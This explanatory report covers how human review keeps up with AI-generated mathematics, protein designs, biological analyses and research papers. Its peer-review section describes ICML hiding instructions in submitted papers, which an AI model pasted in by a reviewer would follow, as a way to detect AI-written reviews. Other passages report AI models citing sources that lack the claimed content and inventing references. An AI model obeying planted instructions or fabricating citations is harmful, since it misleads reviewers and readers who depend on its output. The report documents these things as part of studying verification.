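The referees were limited mostly by the volume of work, since they could have checked any single calculation. Hales had meanwhile started a project called Flyspeck to rewrite the proof in a form that a computer could check completely. He and about 20 collaborators finished in 2014, after 11 years.

### Refereeing AI proofs by hand

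In early 2026 a group of mathematicians launched First Proof, which tests AI on research problems that its contributors have solved but not published. The first batch of ten problems, in February, was open to anyone and was not formally graded. Experts soon questioned solutions that had looked credible, and Scientific American reported that vetting them properly would take days. Some solutions were "nearly impossible to vet for correctness", according to an account from Harvard, where one of the organisers works.

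In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems themselves on ten problems. They recruited 30 referees, three for each problem, after several rounds of invitations. The systems had 24 hours and returned 39 solutions, each at most 12 pages long. The referees met for two days in June, and at least two of them read each solution without knowing which system had written it. For seven of the problems, at least one solution needed no more than minor revisions.

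The AI proofs were awkward to referee because they tended to explain routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes calling a key claim standard or citing a paper that did not contain it. Referees therefore had little reason to trust a page because the one before it looked careful. The grading rules also show how much refereeing normally relies on other people's competence. Referees counted an error as minor if they were so sure a suitable mathematician could fix it that nobody would need to review the fix.

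If all 30 referees worked both days, they spent about one and a half expert days on each solution. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average computing effort of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result. At First Proof's rate, refereeing them all would take about 570 expert days. Three referees for each problem would mean more than 1,100 people with the right specialities. The real burden would probably be heavier, because many research papers run well past 12 pages and First Proof's referees could read several solutions to the same problem.

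Paying a human to referee a result would also cost more than the computing that produced it. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that the computing for each result cost between $100 and $1,000. At an illustrative $100 an hour, a day and a half of refereeing would cost about $1,200. Journals avoid this cost because referees work unpaid, but they also cannot buy more of the referees' time.

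### AI results since October

Many of the results in the October release came with Lean proofs, so the release did not have to wait for all those referees. Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third at the time of the announcement. Four days later, Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean certificates for 42%, which left about 216 results that still needed human referees or a later formalisation. By then OpenAI had withdrawn 3 proofs and repaired another 14, together about 5% of the total. Leech and colleagues regard repairs on this scale as normal for new mathematics.

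Later that month the delay between finding a proof and formalising it shrank to a day, probably less time than a journal editor would need to find a referee. The proof was of the local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI had an AI-written proof for every dimension on 18 October and a Lean version on 19 October, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026).

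OpenAI announced two other results with it and asked experts to do different work on each. The first, also checked in Lean, refuted the exponential time hypothesis. Hundreds of papers rely on this hypothesis, an assumption about how hard certain logic problems are to solve. OpenAI asked three specialists, two of whom had helped to formulate the hypothesis, to lead the effort to verify, study and explain the refutation. The second result was a construction in mathematical physics. 杨 mentions no Lean version of it, and experts, including at least one Nobel laureate, were reviewing the argument itself.

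By December, AI was also helping to solve the most famous problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AIs, or people with heavy AI assistance, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. In mid-2025, the headline news had been that OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, solved the Riemann hypothesis.

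The shortage of referees will affect ordinary papers, however, rather than proofs of famous problems such as the Riemann hypothesis, which will attract plenty of willing readers. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that preprint submissions in some areas have doubled in under a year, and a fixed pool of referees cannot keep up with that growth for long.

### What Lean leaves to people

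To use Lean, someone writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as code. A small program at Lean's core, the kernel, then accepts the theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The same rules apply whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and whether the key step takes one line or a thousand. The kernel won't accept a claim that something follows "by standard arguments", so Lean removes the weakness that made AI proofs so awkward for First Proof's referees.

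The kernel cannot check whether the code expresses the theorem that people had in mind. Suppose an AI produces a Lean proof that no odd number above 1 is perfect. A number is *perfect* if it equals the sum of its divisors other than itself, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3, and whether any odd number is perfect is a very old question. But the definition in the AI's file leaves out the condition "other than itself".

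The proof then takes two lines. Every number *n* above 1 is divisible by 1 and *n*, so its divisors add up to at least *n* + 1, which is more than *n*. Under the faulty definition, no number above 1 is perfect, whether odd or even. The proof is valid, so Lean accepts it, but the theorem is not about perfect numbers as mathematicians define them. Rechecking the proof would not expose the mistake. A person who knows the subject could find it in seconds by testing the definition on 6, which is a perfect number but fails the test because its divisors, counting 6 itself, add up to 12.

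Real statements rest on more definitions. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry: two standard infinite families, sixteen more infinite families "of Lie type", and 26 exceptions. If the code defined "Lie type" so loosely that every simple group qualified, the classification would be trivially true. A reviewer therefore has to read the definition of everything on the list, but can skip any definition that appears only inside the proof, because the theorem holds regardless of what those definitions mean.

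Human reviewers therefore have far less to do for a single theorem than for a textbook, where somebody may want to use any of the theorems. In May 2026 researchers at Meta announced that they had formalised 26 mathematics textbooks, but Quanta Magazine reports that the work was full of errors. In November the company Axiom Math released a Lean version of the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry of about 7,500 pages. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* explains that permanent tags link every piece of code to the passage it represents. A reader can then compare the two directly, but somebody still has to do this.

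Sometimes the original is also unclear. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, some worded ambiguously, and Thomas Bloom, who keeps a website of them, had to work out the most sensible version of each (Quanta Magazine, 2026). He could not have done this by comparing text with code. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June 2026, attributes the difficulty of formalisation to translating between the human and computer versions of a concept.

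When Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* had called for laboratories to supply a "challenge file" for a tool called comparator. The file contains only the theorem and its definitions, and the tool confirms that the long proof proves that theorem. A specialist can then check that the theorem matches the original problem by reading only a few pages of code.

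### From years to days

| Formalisation | Who did it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | Hales and about 20 collaborators | 11 years |
| Feit–Thompson theorem | 15 people | 6 years |
| Four theorems used in the classification, including Feit–Thompson | AI agents with human review | 7 months |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | AI agents at Anthropic | 11 days, later 30 hours |
| Whole classification of finite simple groups | AI agents at Axiom | 24 days |

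The second and third rows come from *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026), a Chinese report on an AI-assisted project led from Tsinghua University. By August, the project had produced more than 994,000 lines of code, and one of its leaders thought a complete check of the classification was still very far off. Axiom published a complete check on 26 October.

The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff at Axiom directed dozens of agents that wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean, a rate equivalent to 625 pages of mathematics a day. A referee who read ten pages a day, with no days off, would need more than four years to read the original proof once.

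The table somewhat overstates how long the human teams needed, because they had to build basic libraries that later projects could reuse. That can explain only part of the gap between years and days, and the agents are getting faster. Anthropic cut its time for formalising Fermat's Last Theorem by a factor of nearly nine in about two months. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had been leading a human effort to formalise the same theorem, now expects agents to formalise new research as it appears.

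These projects also provide an unusual test of human refereeing. Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where its proof had to depart from the published record, as well as many misprints and missing conditions. The most serious concerned a key step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) reports in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Referees and later readers had missed the faulty argument, yet the classification survived. Human review of mathematics seems to have been better at reaching true conclusions than at making sure each argument worked, perhaps because experts' sense of what ought to be true kept unnoticed errors from leading them to false conclusions.

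### Correct but not yet understood

A referee who worked through a proof used to gain some confidence that it was right and some idea of why. Lean provides only the confidence. In 2016 Henry Yuen, a specialist in quantum computing theory, proved a weaker form of a result that OpenAI's model later proved in full. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes the new proof is correct, since there is supposedly a Lean version, but expects to need some time to digest it. Few readers could be better prepared, since the proof starts from his own paper.

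Mathematicians call this later work digestion, and Terence Tao treats it as a separate stage from finding a proof and verifying it. *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026) argues that solving problems was always a proxy for more valuable goals. This proxy worked well while proofs were scarce, because people generally had to understand a problem deeply to solve it. Now that anyone with enough computing power can obtain many proofs, counting solved problems no longer measures progress towards those goals.

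Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, has imagined a library that contains every proof. Visitors would not have to prove or check anything, but they would still have to decide which question to look up and make sense of the answer. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) therefore urges mathematicians to decide what they want from their subject instead of passively asking what will happen to it.

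Using a verified proof that nobody has read may still be acceptable. Mathematicians constantly rely on theorems whose proofs they haven't read, and Quanta Magazine notes that no human had fully understood the classification. Anyone who cited it was trusting a chain of colleagues, at least one of whom had published a wrong argument. A Lean proof is a better reason for trust than such a chain. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of the University of Oxford opposes keeping problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working, and wants to enlarge public knowledge and understanding whether people or AI make the discoveries, but does not go as far as defending unread proofs.

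The main reply, from Cohn (2026) in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, is that usefulness and understanding cannot be separated, because people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to ask next. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, makes the related point that if the relevant mathematicians came to understand the new ideas in all 372 papers of the October release, they could use them for many new things, some of them practical. He adds that people could instead leave the understanding and applying to AI as well.

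Both sides can be right about different uses. An engineer or mathematician who only needs to know that a statement is true can rely on Lean, provided someone has checked the statement. Someone who wants to adapt the method to a new problem has to understand it or rely on an AI that does. The case against unread proofs is therefore weaker than it was in 2025, when AI could rarely develop an idea further by itself, but it still has some force because checking statements also takes understanding. For example, checking a statement that 6 is perfect requires knowing what a perfect number is. If AI-written mathematics comes to rest on new concepts that nobody understands, nobody will be able to tell whether their definitions are right, and mathematics will have reached a competence limit even though the proofs are correct.

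Mathematicians digest a proof quickly when its ideas are familiar. Roman Sauer, a mathematician who responded to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), soon recognised one of his own favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems. Less familiar results need more work. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points. According to OpenAI, a group of outside mathematicians then checked the argument and wrote a companion paper to explain it. People enjoy doing this for one celebrated result, but few would volunteer to do it for hundreds of results.

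The profession also gives mathematicians little reason to write up results that others have claimed, since credit goes to whoever is first. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis (2026) recalls that he once announced a theorem on a conference slide without writing out the proof, which removed the incentive for anyone else to do so. An AI that claims hundreds of results at once could have the same effect on whole fields. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that departments reward people who turn a verified AI proof into readable mathematics. It also says that authors remain responsible for their claims even when a machine has checked them. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* says AI laboratories should pay for the work of making proofs readable without directing it, and OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences.

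Machines already check the steps of any proof that has a Lean version, and at the current speed of formalisation most new results could soon have one. Humans still match the statements, but this is fairly light work because a definition checked once can be reused in thousands of theorems. The main limit on human review is now how quickly specialists can digest the results. If a specialist needed two weeks for each of the 372 results, the October release alone would take about 16 working years, and a second specialist who wanted to use the same ideas would have to repeat much of that work.

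## Biology, where experiments do the checking

A biologist usually can't tell from reading a new protein design whether the protein will work, whereas a specialist can usually check each step of a proof by reading it carefully. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a small designed one may contain a hundred or so. The chain folds into a shape, and whether that shape sticks to its target depends on how a great many atoms line up. Experts can reject some designs by eye, such as ones likely to clump together in water, but a design that looks fine can still fail.

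A proposed drug target, meaning a molecule in the body that a drug might act on, is also hard to judge by reading. An expert can say whether the mechanism is plausible, but the drug may still fail because cells often compensate when it blocks one of their processes. Biologists disagreed with many answers in *Humanity's Last Exam* even though they could consult published research, and no published research gives the answer to a new hypothesis.

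Biologists therefore settle such questions with an experiment. A binding test measures whether a protein sticks to its target and, like a machine check, gives a result that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the design. But it takes days and costs over $100 per design, and someone has to decide what to measure.

### From computer filter to clinical trial

Designers usually first filter their designs with software that predicts how each protein will fold and bind. Boltz's *Estimate cost for a protein library screen*, a page for users of its prediction software, gives an example price of $0.05 per protein. The best designs then go to a laboratory, which makes each protein and measures its binding. Adaptyv Bio's *Let your users test protein designs in a real lab* lists $99 for the test and $17.49 for materials, a total of $116.49 per design, or about 2,300 times the price of the computer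 check. The fastest package in GenScript's *Meet the AIDD Agent* takes four days to go from sequence to binding data.

Later tests need more protein, which often has to come from living cells. Twist Bioscience's *For AI drug discovery* gives 8 to 11 business days for production in human kidney cells and 11 to 14 in hamster ovary cells. Baylor College of Medicine lists a 120-millilitre culture of human cells at $453 to $725 and a litre at $1,857 to $2,972.

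| Check | Question | Time | Cost | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer filter | Does the predicted shape fit the target? | Minutes | About $0.05 per design | 90 of up to 1,000 |
| Binding test | Does the real protein stick to the target? | 4 days or more | About $116 per design | About 10% of new small proteins |
| Cell test | Does it affect living cells as intended? | Weeks | Hundreds of dollars or more for the material alone | 6 of 11 drugs |
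| Animal test | Does it work in a whole body, and does it do harm? | Months to years | Thousands to millions of dollars | Rarely published |
| Clinical trials | Does it help patients safely? | Several years | Millions to hundreds of millions of dollars | About 1 in 10 |

The first three pass rates come from the projects described below, and the last two are rough figures for drugs in general. Because the rates come from different projects, multiplying them would not give any one design's odds of success.

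### The laboratory cost of a binder

In November 2026 OpenAI tested whether its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design proteins. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence of binding for all five targets. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins, and specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), OpenAI's partner Onava made and tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound. The other 287 failed, although they had also passed the software filter.

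Results varied greatly by target. A Japanese report, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), lists 18 binders for the immune protein IL-17A but only one for the nerve-growth receptor TrkA. The overall binding rate was lower than the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, though nobody tested the two side by side. In a second experiment, GPT-6 models rewrote parts of working antibodies rather than designing new ones, and about two-thirds of the results bound.

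*Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) describes an effort to design proteins that bind GM2A, a protein involved in a rare inherited disease. An earlier effort had tested 30 designs and found none that bound. This time an AI agent could try up to 1,000 designs on a computer, and the researchers sent 90 of them to the laboratory Adaptyv Bio. It made and tested 89, and nine bound to GM2A.

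At Adaptyv's list price, the laboratory cost of each binder would be:

| Designs | Tested | Bound | Cost per binder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2, new small proteins | 322 | 35 | $1,072 |
| GM2A campaign, new small proteins | 90 | 9 | $1,165 |
| GPT-6 models, rewritten nanobody loops | 182 | 128 | $166 |
| GPT-6 models, rewritten antibody fragments | 272 | 179 | $177 |

The cost per binder rises to about $1,750 if only the six of the nine GM2A binders that bound tightly enough to meet a stricter standard are counted. The list price also covers only one measurement. If Onava measured each of OpenAI's 35 apparent binders twice more at the same price, and all of them were confirmed, the cost would be about $1,300 per binder.

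Published hit rates can also leave out failures that a customer would have to pay for. *ProteoCraft* (2026) reports that 4 of 9 nanobodies (small antibody fragments) bound, but the 9 include only designs that the laboratory produced successfully.

Even $1,750 is far less than the cost of developing a drug, and a team that wants one binder doesn't need to test hundreds of designs. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview run design campaigns of 24 to 48 hours against 16 targets, with no human input into the design decisions. The models delivered 30 ranked designs per target, and two outside laboratories made and tested every one. Of the 15 targets that gave interpretable measurements, 14 had at least one binder. Testing 30 designs at Adaptyv's price costs about $3,500, so cost is unlikely to stop anyone from checking whether a promising design binds.

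### Testing hypotheses in cells

Checking a hypothesis about disease takes more work than checking whether a protein binds. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a Google system in which AI agents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. The researchers asked the system for approved drugs that might also treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Oncologists read the top 30 suggestions and picked five to test, and three of those slowed the growth of leukaemia cells.

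In a harder round, the system had to suggest drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against the disease. Experts picked three, and one worked. For liver scarring, experts chose three of the system's proposed targets, and drugs aimed at two of them worked in miniature liver tissues grown from human cells.

Experts had approved all 11 of these drugs or targets after reading the case for them, and five still failed. The experts probably did better than they would have by picking from the list at random, but confirming that would require testing the suggestions they passed over. Gottweis and colleagues consider large-scale laboratory validation infeasible because each experiment takes so much time and money.

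A drug that succeeds in cell experiments may also turn out to be less useful as a treatment. KIRA6, the drug that worked in the harder round, inhibited one type of leukaemia cell at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, while non-leukaemia control cells needed 180. But two other types of leukaemia cell needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose high enough to treat those would also inhibit the control cells. Binimetinib, one of the first five, inhibited three types of leukaemia cell at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar. But in an earlier trial, it did little on its own for patients with advanced leukaemia. Gottweis and colleagues suggest trying it at an earlier stage of treatment, which would require another trial.

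### Checking a whole analysis

Some systems also do the analysis. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, describe one from the company Edison Scientific that takes a dataset and a research question and works for up to 12 hours. In an average run, it reads 1,500 papers and writes 42,000 lines of code. Scientists checked 102 statements from three of its reports without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited for them. The published percentages imply these counts:

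| Type of statement | How scientists checked it | Held up |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Redid the analysis | 47 of 55 (85.5%) |
| Literature | Searched published research | 23 of 28 (82.1%) |
| Interpretation | Judged whether it followed from the results | 11 of 19 (57.9%) |
| All | | 81 of 102 (79.4%) |

Interpretations were the quickest to check and the most often wrong. There were only 19, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Mitchener and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to a tendency to treat statistically significant results as scientifically important.

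Errors in the data analysis were harder to spot. In one case, Kosmos reported a strong correlation between two substances in mouse brains. A scientist who redid the analysis found only a weak one, apparently because Kosmos had mixed up the values for some of the mice. Someone who only read the report would have had no reason to suspect the error.

Mitchener and colleagues do not report how long the checking took, but it can be roughly estimated from their assumption that an expert needs two hours for a data analysis and 15 minutes to read a paper. If each literature or interpretation statement took 15 minutes, checking the 102 statements would take about 120 hours, most of it spent redoing analyses. An average Kosmos report contains three or four discoveries with about 25 claims each, so checking a whole report at the same pace would take two to three working weeks.

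The scientist still saves time, because outside research groups estimated that the work in a full run would have taken them about six months. But a laboratory that ran Kosmos every night would need more than ten people to check every claim. At 79% accuracy, about five claims in each discovery would be wrong, and the laboratory would not know which ones without checking. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but that would not shorten the checking, because a correct analysis takes as long to redo as a wrong one.

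Some of this checking takes little more than computing time. *When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) audited three Kosmos hypotheses about radiation by comparing them with random alternatives. Kosmos had proposed that a group of DNA-repair genes predicts how strongly cells respond to radiation. In the four types of cell with data, the relationship was weak and in the opposite direction, and three-quarters of randomly chosen gene groups showed a relationship at least as strong. A 12-gene score for predicting the return of prostate cancer beat about 98% of random scores on one measure but only about 63% on another.

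The remaining hypothesis was about two genes. One did no better than a typical random gene, but the other, CDO1, did better than all but 0.39% of random genes. Nusrat and Nusrat count CDO1 as a well-supported discovery, but that may overstate the evidence. They used the same data as Kosmos, and 0.39% of 10,000 random genes is 39 genes. A system that searched thousands of genes for a strong correlation would probably find one like CDO1 by chance, so CDO1 needs a test on new cells.

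### Automated laboratories

Automation is the main way to run more experiments. GenScript offers more than ten kinds of binding and quality test, with results in two days, and advertises a capacity of up to 4,000 a day, or 20,000 in a five-day week. At Adaptyv's price, 20,000 binding tests would cost about $2.3 million, so most customers could not afford to use that full capacity. If 11% of the designs bound, someone would also have to test about 2,200 binders from that week in cells, so faster binding tests mostly move the backlog to the cell tests.

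An AI agent can place these orders itself. Adaptyv Bio lets customers' programs choose a target, submit sequences and collect the results without anyone filling in a form. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), agents designed aptamers, which are short strands of DNA that fold up and bind to a target. They used the results of each round to design the next:

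| Target | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myoglobin, a muscle protein | 20 of 196 (10%) | 9 of 244 (4%) | 184 of 549 (34%) |
| Thrombin, a clotting protein | 0 of 167 (0%) | 54 of 208 (26%) | 131 of 311 (42%) |

The early rounds also show why laboratory results need interpretation. The thrombin designs failed in the first round because the strands' ends, which the test procedure requires, stuck to their middles. Bad design ideas would have produced the same result of zero. With myoglobin, the success rate fell in the second round after an extra test removed strands that stuck to the experimental material instead of the protein. Without that test, the agents would have learned to design strands that stick to the material.

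People still do much of the work around the machines. In Anthropic's campaign, people wrote the working knowledge of an expert design team into one long prompt, and outside laboratories made and measured the proteins. People also choose which diseases to work on, keep the instruments running, and decide how strong a result has to be. The amount of this work depends more on the number of projects than on the number of samples, so automation can greatly increase the number of tests per person.

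### Testing only the best candidates

For binding, it largely doesn't matter how many designs AI produces, because a laboratory needs to test only the best candidates. If each design on a ranked list has an 11% chance of binding, testing 30 gives a 97% chance of finding at least one binder. The designer loses little by missing other good ones.

Testing only a short list of designs is riskier for hard targets. If OpenAI spread its 322 designs evenly over the five targets, its success rate for TrkA was about 1.6%, and 30 tests at that rate would have only a 38% chance of finding a binder. Nobody knows in advance which targets will be hard, so a failed list of 30 is weak evidence that a target can't be bound. The GM2A campaign succeeded after a failure like this.

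The ranking is also easy to overrate. Nine of the GM2A agent's 90 chosen designs bound. If the agent used its full budget of 1,000 designs, it rejected 910. If none of those would have bound, 90 designs picked at random would have included about one binder, and the ranking improved on chance by a factor of 11. If a tenth of them would have bound, the ranking did no better than chance. A laboratory can find out how much the ranking helped by testing some of the rejected designs.

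*ProtDBench* (2026) makes this kind of comparison with designs that laboratories have already tested. For each target, it measures precision, the share of a filter's picks that bind, and recall, the share of all binders that the filter keeps. High precision is enough for finding one usable binder, but finding the best binder, or concluding that a target is hopeless, also requires high recall.

AI ranking is good enough when it predicts the property that matters and laboratory results on similar targets have confirmed that higher-ranked designs do better. The aptamer researchers used software that could discard badly folded strands but had no information about the target protein, so it could not replace the binding test. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* calls computer evaluations of protein models "often of limited value" because a better score may not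 mean a more useful protein.

There may be no good way to rank broader scientific claims. Mitchener and colleagues know of no automated way to judge reliably whether a Kosmos claim is accurate, new and important. A scientist who reads only the most exciting claims may even do worse than one who reads at random, because a mistake in the data can make a result look exciting.

### What clinical trials have to wait for

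Ranking helps least with safety. A binding score contains almost no information about whether a protein will damage the liver after two years of treatment. oaoage notes that OpenAI's designs still need to be tested for specificity (whether they stick to anything else), stability, biological activity and safety.

Faster machines don't remove this feedback delay, because much of it is time spent waiting for people's bodies to respond. Testing whether a drug prevents cancer from returning within five years requires following patients for five years. Detecting rare harms also requires many patients. To show at the usual 95% confidence that a side effect affects fewer than one person in 10,000, a trial would need about 30,000 patients with no cases. Few trials are that large, so some harms appear only after the drug is on sale.

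Developing a drug usually takes 10 to 15 years. Suppose a drug takes 12, of which 7 are clinical trials. If AI and robots did all the earlier work instantly, patients would still wait 7 years. AI could shorten the trials somewhat by finding suitable patients faster or by helping researchers run more trials at once. Researchers can also measure an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, instead of waiting to see who survives. But they first have to show that the sign predicts survival, which takes a long study, and it may not do so for a new kind of drug.

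Choosing better candidates would save more. If one drug in five succeeded in trials instead of one in ten, the same number of trials would yield twice as many treatments, though each trial would take just as long. AI could plausibly achieve this by using past trials to predict which drugs will fail, but checking its predictions will take years of new trials.

Regulators require trials before a drug goes on sale, so a surge of AI-designed drugs would wait in a queue instead of reaching patients unchecked. Biology's review capacity could therefore fall far behind its output while nearly every approved drug was still checked thoroughly. Biological hypotheses lack this safeguard because anyone can publish one without an experiment.

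## Research papers and peer review

A biologist who wants to publish an untested hypothesis usually has to get it through peer review, in which other researchers read the paper and advise whether to accept it. Machine learning has an unusually good public record of this process. Its main outlets are yearly conferences that review full papers, and several publish their numbers of papers and reviewers. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) also publishes the reviews, including those of rejected papers.

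### Submissions and reviewers

The table compares ICLR with three other large conferences (ICML, NeurIPS and AAAI). ICLR (2026) and NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) give official counts. The ICML figures come from *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), and the AAAI figures come from *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026). ICLR's 2025 count comes from a weaker source, AI CERTS's *ICLR Spike Highlights Academic Saturation*.

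| Conference | Submissions at start | Submissions at end | Growth per year | Reviewers at end | Papers per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 9,467 (2020) | 21,575 (2025) | 18% | 20,518 | 1.1 |
| ICML | 6,538 (2023) | 24,661 (2026) | 56% | 17,886 | 1.4 |
| AAAI | about 14,500 (2025) | nearly 29,000 (2026) | about 100% | 28,000 | 1.0 |
| ICLR | 11,672 (2025) | 19,525 (2026) | 67% | 18,054 | 1.1 |

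ICLR 2027 received about 60,000 papers, three times as many as the year before, according to a social media post by Hiemstra (2026). The count is unofficial and may include papers that ICLR later removed for breaking its submission limits.

Up to 2026, conferences recruited many more reviewers as submissions grew. AAAI's committee tripled while its submissions doubled, so the number of papers per reviewer fell by about a third. ICLR will find it harder to recruit enough reviewers. Its reviewers wrote 4.2 reviews each in 2026, and each paper received about four. At that rate, 60,000 papers would need 240,000 reviews. That would take about 57,000 people writing 4.2 reviews each, or 13 reviews from each of the 2026 reviewers.

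ICLR gets many of its reviewers by requiring authors to review. According to 机器之心's *ICLR 2027首轮评审，槽点有点多* (2026), each submission must have a qualified author who agrees to review at least three papers, unless none of its authors qualifies. Anyone with three or more submissions must review at least six papers. In 2026, a fifth of papers had no qualified author. If that share holds and every other paper supplies a different reviewer who does three reviews, the rule yields 2.4 reviews per submission. ICLR needs volunteers for the remaining reviews, but most of its review capacity now grows with submissions.

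In the crossover formula, this makes *v* nearly as large as *g*, which can postpone the volume limit for a long time. But it may bring the competence limit closer, because a fast-growing field has more newcomers than experts. In 2025 NeurIPS had to appoint more first-time area chairs, who oversee reviewers and recommend decisions. One ICLR 2027 reviewer admitted not having the background to evaluate the assigned paper well. The author appreciated the honesty because other reviewers had reported high confidence while misunderstanding the basics of a field.

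### How much of the growth is due to AI

The number of machine-learning papers was growing quickly before AI could do much to help write them. paulgp analysed arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review, and found that the number of new machine-learning papers grew 18% a year in both 2022–24 and 2024–26. Between those periods, annual growth rose from 14% to 19% in economics and from 9% to 14% in statistics. These increases are much smaller than the conference figures might suggest.

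Some reports of a surge in arXiv submissions count papers by the date of their latest revision. A 2023 paper revised last month then counts as new, which inflates the totals for the most recent months. Chang (2026), in *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications*, noticed that a much-discussed rise in theoretical physics papers, from 780 in December 2024 to 1,192 a year later, relied on this kind of count. Anyone who reports that submissions in a field have doubled should first check which date they used.

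Conference submissions have grown much faster than arXiv papers. If ICML's submissions had grown 18% a year from 2023, it would have received about 10,700 papers in 2026 instead of 24,661. AI probably explains part of the difference, but not all of it. Authors often resubmit rejected papers elsewhere, so one paper can appear in several conferences' totals. Data & Society reports that arXiv's rejection rate has climbed sharply since 2023, so counts of posted papers miss some of the growth in what people write.

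ICLR blames much of the recent rise in submissions on papers with no author qualified to review, which made up about 20% (3,900) of its 2026 submissions. Even if there had been none the year before, they would account for only half of the 2026 increase. The tripling for 2027 is harder to explain without AI, because the number of machine-learning researchers can't have tripled in a year.

Journals show a similar but weaker pattern. The Scholarly Kitchen (2026) reports that submissions in early 2026 were up 81% at journals that had been receiving fewer than 15 a quarter, and 20% at those that had been receiving more than 1,500. People with AI-written papers may be seeking the least selective journals, though small journals can also grow by a large percentage for ordinary reasons.

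### Papers and reviews written by AI

Most estimates of AI writing come from detectors, which are models trained to tell AI text from human text. NeuronFeed, a news aggregator, describes a study that ran one on 12,750 arXiv papers. The detector flagged 0.4% of papers from before ChatGPT's release, an estimate of its false-alarm rate. It flagged 30% to 40% of recent papers overall, with rates of 65% in computer science and 0.7% in mathematics. The mathematics rate may be low only because the detector can't classify pages full of equations.

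A paper flagged as AI-written may still report research that people did themselves. Kim and colleagues cite a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which the detectors often labelled human-written reviews as AI-written when the reviewer had only used AI to polish them. Even a detector with a 0.4% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 300 of ICLR's 76,139 reviews if people had written all of them. ICLR therefore ran two detectors, told area chairs only about reviews that both flagged as entirely AI-generated, and left the chairs to judge the quality of those reviews.

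The company Pangram Labs estimated that AI had written 21% of ICLR's 2026 reviews in full, according to AI CERTS. If those reviews were spread at random and each paper had four reviews, about 61% of papers would have had at least one review written entirely by AI, but only 0.2% would have had no human-written review.

ICML had two policies on reviewers' use of AI in 2026. One banned it, and the other allowed reviewers to use it to understand papers and polish their own writing, but not to judge the work. Pangram's detector classed 52.2% of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 37.0% under the looser policy. But in an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used AI. Either the detector flagged too many reviews, or people who broke the rule were less likely to answer the survey or admit it.

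ICML also detected AI use by several hundred reviewers by hiding instructions in papers. A person would not normally see these instructions, but an AI model would follow them and leave a recognisable trace in the review. This method catches reviewers who paste a whole paper into a model and copy the answer, but not those who rewrite the answer.

### Fabricated references and results

AI models sometimes invent references, and reviewers often miss them. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports that the detection company GPTZero found more than 50 fabrications in ICLR 2026 submissions that several human reviewers had overlooked. In January 2026, GPTZero also reported about 100 invented citations in about 50 papers that NeurIPS had accepted the previous autumn, roughly 1% of the papers it scanned.

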